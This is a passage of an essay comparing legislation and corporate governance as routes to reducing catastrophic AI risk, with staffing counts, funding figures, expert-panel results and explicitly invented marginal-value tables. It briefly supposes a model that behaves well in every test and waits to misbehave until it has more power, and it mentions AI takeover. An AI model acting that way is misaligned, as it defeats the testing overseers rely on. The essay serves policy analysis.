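Supporters of a pause argue that it would give Congress time to write better laws. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, told AP that this is one reason to halt frontier development. A voluntary six-week delay like Anthropic's would give Congress very little time, less than a fifth of the eight months that Illinois needed for its first duties.

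A bill drafted in advance can still address the wrong problem. 80,000 Hours recounts that Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that mainly addressed prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegally made fentanyl spread. After the summer of 2026, legislators may concentrate on agents that break into other companies' computers. A law written only for those cases could miss a model that behaves well in every test and waits to misbehave until it has more power.

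## Where extra effort is scarcer and counts for more

It takes people to draft good bills before a crisis and to persuade companies to adopt rules they don't need. In 2022, Campos thought too few people worked on corporate governance, while one of his readers thought too few worked on policy. Neither had a count of the people working on each, but others have since tried to make one.

### How many people work on each route

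In September 2025 a contributor to an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same person had put the non-technical group at about 100 in 2022, so Campos and his reader were arguing about how to divide a very small field.

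The contributor searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated from their websites how many staff each devoted to AI safety. The list doesn't separate work on governments from work on companies. The table below regroups it by employer and adds three sets of model testers whom the contributor had counted as technical.

| Employer | Non-technical staff | Staff who test models |
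|---|---|---|
| Government bodies in Britain, the EU and the US | 85 | 50 |
| Advocacy groups | 79 | – |
| Research institutes and others | 285 | – |
| Governance teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 20 | – |
| Groups that rate companies or support whistleblowers | 20 | – |
| METR and Apollo Research | – | 50 |

If the first three rows count as the policy route and the last three as the company route, policy had about 499 people and companies had 90. Leaving out the testers increases the ratio, with 449 people in policy and 40 in companies.

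The company figures are almost certainly too low. The list omits governance staff at Anthropic, and there is no good public count of the people at any developer who write its safety framework, check whether the company follows it, or advise the board. Some of the policy figures are too high. A researcher at one institute, listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing. The list also omits the congressional aides and state officials who handle AI along with many other subjects, though they may influence a bill more than anyone at a think tank.

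### Researchers and advocates

Another count, from spring 2025, suggests that Campos and his reader could both have been right. It covers only the United States and comes from a series of forum posts arguing that the field does too much research and too little advocacy. Using job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, the writer counted 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The count leaves out government employees, most professors and anyone doing technical work. The writer worked for an advocacy group that most of the large AI safety funders had declined to support. The list of names was not published, so other people can't easily check the count.

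The writer argues that governance research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. With 56 advocates, one more researcher has to make each of them about 1.8% more effective to do as much good as a 57th advocate would. The first few researchers probably manage that easily, but the 200th seems unlikely to. Many researchers also brief officials, but the writer calculated that even if all researchers spent a tenth of their time on this and were half as effective at it as advocates, there would still be almost three researchers for every advocate.

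This reasoning is persuasive about the direction of the imbalance but less persuasive about its size. Research can also help companies, regulators and people in other countries, none of whom are among the 56. Some researchers would also make poor advocates, as the writer accepts. A researcher who would be half as good as a typical advocate can justify staying in research by making the advocates only 0.9% more effective.

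There may have been too many people writing about national policy and too few trying to get it adopted. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, similarly thinks that putting ideas into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with them. It adds that state governments move faster than Washington, and that their jobs are less competitive and the field is less crowded.

### Money

Funding is growing quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is more than doubling its donations in 2026 and that another funder, Macroscopic, is more than tripling its own. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, also plans to give a lot, though Manifund, a charitable funding platform, reports that the foundation has no way for people to apply for AI safety grants. The other big funders have been in the field for years, so AI's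 growing prominence hasn't yet brought in many new large donors.

*A genealogy of AI safety* describes a sharp rise in governance funding since the release of ChatGPT, but no reliable figures show how much goes to each route. Many organisations do several kinds of work. When one analyst sorted 89 organisations that a single funder had recommended in 2025, the best available method was to average a minimum and a maximum estimate for each cause.

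Lobbying spending is easier to see because American law requires lobbyists to disclose it. By one advocate's tally, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about 340 times the $310,000 spent by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since the industry also lobbies on matters such as chip exports and the Center for AI Safety isn't the only group on its side. By 2026 the two sides' campaign money was much more evenly matched. But a few experienced lobbyists for safety rules would still add noticeably to the effort in Washington.

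Donors can fund less on the company side. They can pay outside groups to rate or test developers, but they can't pay for a seat on the committee that decides whether to release a model. Developers employ the people with the most direct influence and can add more whenever they want. In November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, more than the 2025 list included for the whole company route, although many of them presumably do technical work.

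### Why a field can be empty

A small number of workers is good evidence of high value only if newcomers can enter the field and do useful work. In 2021 the head of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance explained in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that, although the field was badly neglected, the funder had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants to spend its money as fast as it wanted. Few people had the right skills and motivation, and after hundreds of hours of discussion, experienced people still disagreed about which goals would help, and even about whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely.

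People now know more about what to ask of companies, but access is still a problem. An outsider can publish a critique of a safety framework without permission, but usually needs a job at the company or an invitation from it to see the test results the framework depends on, or to argue against a launch before managers decide. So the small number of people working on corporate governance may be due to companies opening few posts. If a company would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, the person who gets the job adds only the remaining 10%.

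Insiders may also lose some independence. Their salary and shares depend on the company's success, most of their friends may work there, and managers can dismiss them, as OpenAI did with three safety staff in 2026. Insiders can be very useful for measures that managers are willing to consider, but much less useful for measures that would make the company lose its lead. Embedded evaluators who take no money from the company avoid part of this problem, but there are only a few.

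80,000 Hours points out that most federal jobs in the US require citizenship and that many are partisan, so a past donation to one party can rule someone out while the other holds the White House. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one takes so long. It also thinks government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance careers, partly because, as Karnofsky argues, bad policies are hard to reverse. For example, an official might help pass a weak law that leaves people believing the danger is under control.

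### What experts thought could work

Extra people don't help much on a route that can't succeed, and one expert panel was pessimistic about strict laws. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study that RAND ran in January and February 2025 with 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Over three rounds, the experts judged how well 11 categories of legal and policy measures would encourage behaviour that makes a catastrophe less likely.

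The panel wasn't enthusiastic about any of the policy categories. It considered most of them uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more doubtful about feasibility over the rounds. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the two most promising categories, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. The panel also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

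ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a summary of the RAND report, gives average effectiveness scores of 3.3 for measures aimed at developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. That order makes sense because malicious users have little reason to obey a safety standard. But the scores need confirming, because the summary doesn't give the scale and mentions 16 experts where RAND has 24. It also contradicts RAND's own account by saying that the experts found nearly all the categories desirable.

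These rankings seem to favour company practice, but they don't show that mandatory audits would fail if they became law. A measure can rank low because it wouldn't reduce the risk or because it couldn't pass. When *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits are effective. The two panels considered different risks and may have had different kinds of audit in mind, but both results would make sense if experts think audits would work and doubt that Congress will require them.

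The panel was also small and entirely American, and it met before California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws and before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Illinois made audits mandatory in 2026, with little opposition at the final vote. This suggests that the experts were too pessimistic about the states, though they have been right so far about Congress.

A larger and later panel had less faith in companies acting alone. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts placed competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harm, gave both developers and governments responsibility for dealing with the risks, and thought voluntary action needed to be backed by rules and enforcement. Even RAND's preferred measures need some law. Romanosky and colleagues suggest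 safe harbours to protect researchers from being sued for probing a model's weaknesses, and these need law because a company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

### The value of one more worker

We can roughly estimate how much one more person would add to each route by multiplying the chance that it can take effect in time by the share of catastrophic risk it would remove if it did, then dividing by the number of people already working on it. The division assumes that each doubling of the workforce adds about the same benefit, so the 1,000th person adds much less than the tenth. All the figures in this table are invented.

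| | Chance of acting in time | Risk removed if it does | People already on it | Value of one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous AI comes soon** | | | | |
| Law | 0.3 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.00006 |
| Companies | 0.75 | 4% | 200 | 0.00015 |
| **Dangerous AI comes later** | | | | |
| Law | 0.6 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.00012 |
| Companies | 0.75 | 2% | 200 | 0.000075 |

If dangerous AI comes soon, one more worker does two and a half times as much good at companies as on law. If it comes later, one more worker on law does 60% more good than one at companies, because legislators have more time and improving one company achieves less when more companies are competing. The values are useful only for comparing the rows, since nobody knows how much doubling either workforce would achieve.

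In both cases, a successful law removes at least five times as much risk as company practice. Extra work on company practice still reduces more risk in the first case, partly because so few people do it. That holds as long as more than twice as many people work on law. In the second case, where dangerous AI comes later, extra company work reduces more risk only if more than eight times as many people work on law. The 2025 list shows 5.5 times as many if testers such as METR staff count as working on corporate governance, which leaves both results unchanged. If they don't count, the figure is 11, and extra company work reduces more risk in both cases.

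The calculation also treats the routes as separate, although Karnofsky hoped that company practice would lead to law. Suppose that in the second case the 200 people working on companies also raise the chance of a timely law by 10 percentage points, from 0.6 to 0.7. This adds 0.1 × 20% ÷ 200 = 0.0001 to the value of each person's work, bringing it to 0.000175. The value of work on law also rises slightly, to 0.00014, because that route is now more likely to succeed, but company work is worth more. The two are equal if company work raises the chance of law by a little under 6 points.

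Company work could instead make legislators think they needn't act. In the first case, it would lose its lead only if it lowered the chance of a law by more than 11 percentage points. Whether company practice helps or hinders legislation can therefore matter as much as how many people work on each route, and it is much harder to measure.

### Acting on different timelines

Judging by the table, short timelines seem to favor working on companies, and Delaney partly agrees in *What timelines to act on*. He thinks governance work inside AI developers can matter on very short timelines, while policy in China and in middle powers matters more on medium and longer ones. But he considers US government policy useful on almost any timeline. That is plausible, because officials can already use emergency and export-control powers within days, and people in Washington might influence other things besides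 new laws.

Delaney also gives reasons to plan for AGI arriving early and reasons to plan for it arriving late. If AGI comes soon, few people will have had the chance to help, so each of them counts for more, and the state of the world is easier to predict. Someone who prepares for an early date can usually change plans if AGI turns out to be further off, but someone who prepares for a late date may have no time left if it comes early. One reason to plan for a later date is that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Another is that some work, such as building a movement or negotiating a treaty, can't be rushed at the end. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration won't listen to advocates for safety rules has a further reason to plan for a later date.

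In a January 2026 note, Forethought tried to weigh considerations like these by comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concluded that efforts to prevent AI from taking control probably have the most leverage if automation is 2 to 10 years away, with people who can do useful work immediately having the most at the short end of that range and funders at the long end.

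The difference arises because it takes time to turn money into useful work. If automation comes by 2027, it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well, since new organisations would barely have time to hire and train anyone. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it about two to six times as large. But governments and other donors would also have longer to notice the problem, so any one funder's money might be less needed.

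Forethought also estimates that a future in which people keep control would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027. A slower transition would make it less likely that a few people end up with most of the power. At the upper end of that range, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline is worth as much as reducing it by 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. The estimate depends on contestable judgements about what makes a future good. People who care only about avoiding the catastrophe can ignore this adjustment, and planning for short timelines then looks somewhat better.

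### Choosing a job and choosing a portfolio

Funders can support both routes and prepare for several timelines at once. A single funder assigning all 1,200 people in the invented example would do the most good by dividing them in proportion to each route's chance of success multiplied by the risk it would remove. It would assign 800 to law and 400 to companies if dangerous AI comes soon, and about 1,067 and 133 if it comes later. If it thought the two cases equally likely, it would choose 960 and 240, moving only 40 people from law to companies.

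So even large disagreements about timelines may justify only small changes to the field as a whole. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* likewise argues that taking uncertainty seriously matters for each person's plans, but even more for the whole portfolio of work. Campos thought short timelines should also make funders more willing to back an essential organisation whose founders are good but not ideal. One reader was extremely worried by such gambles, which tend to look good only to someone very confident that AGI is near. A funder can limit the danger by making a few of these bets and keeping most of its money in work that would be useful on any timeline.

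One person can't split a career 80/20 between Congress and OpenAI. Delaney thinks people should specialise according to where they already are, even if they all agree about AI timelines, with those at frontier developers or in key government posts concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

Personal fit can outweigh the difference between the routes. If the two cases are equally likely, one more worker at companies is worth 0.0001125 and one more on law is worth 0.00009, a gap of 25%. Anyone who would be more than 25% better at legislative work than at company work should choose law. Most people who have tried both kinds of job would probably notice a larger difference.
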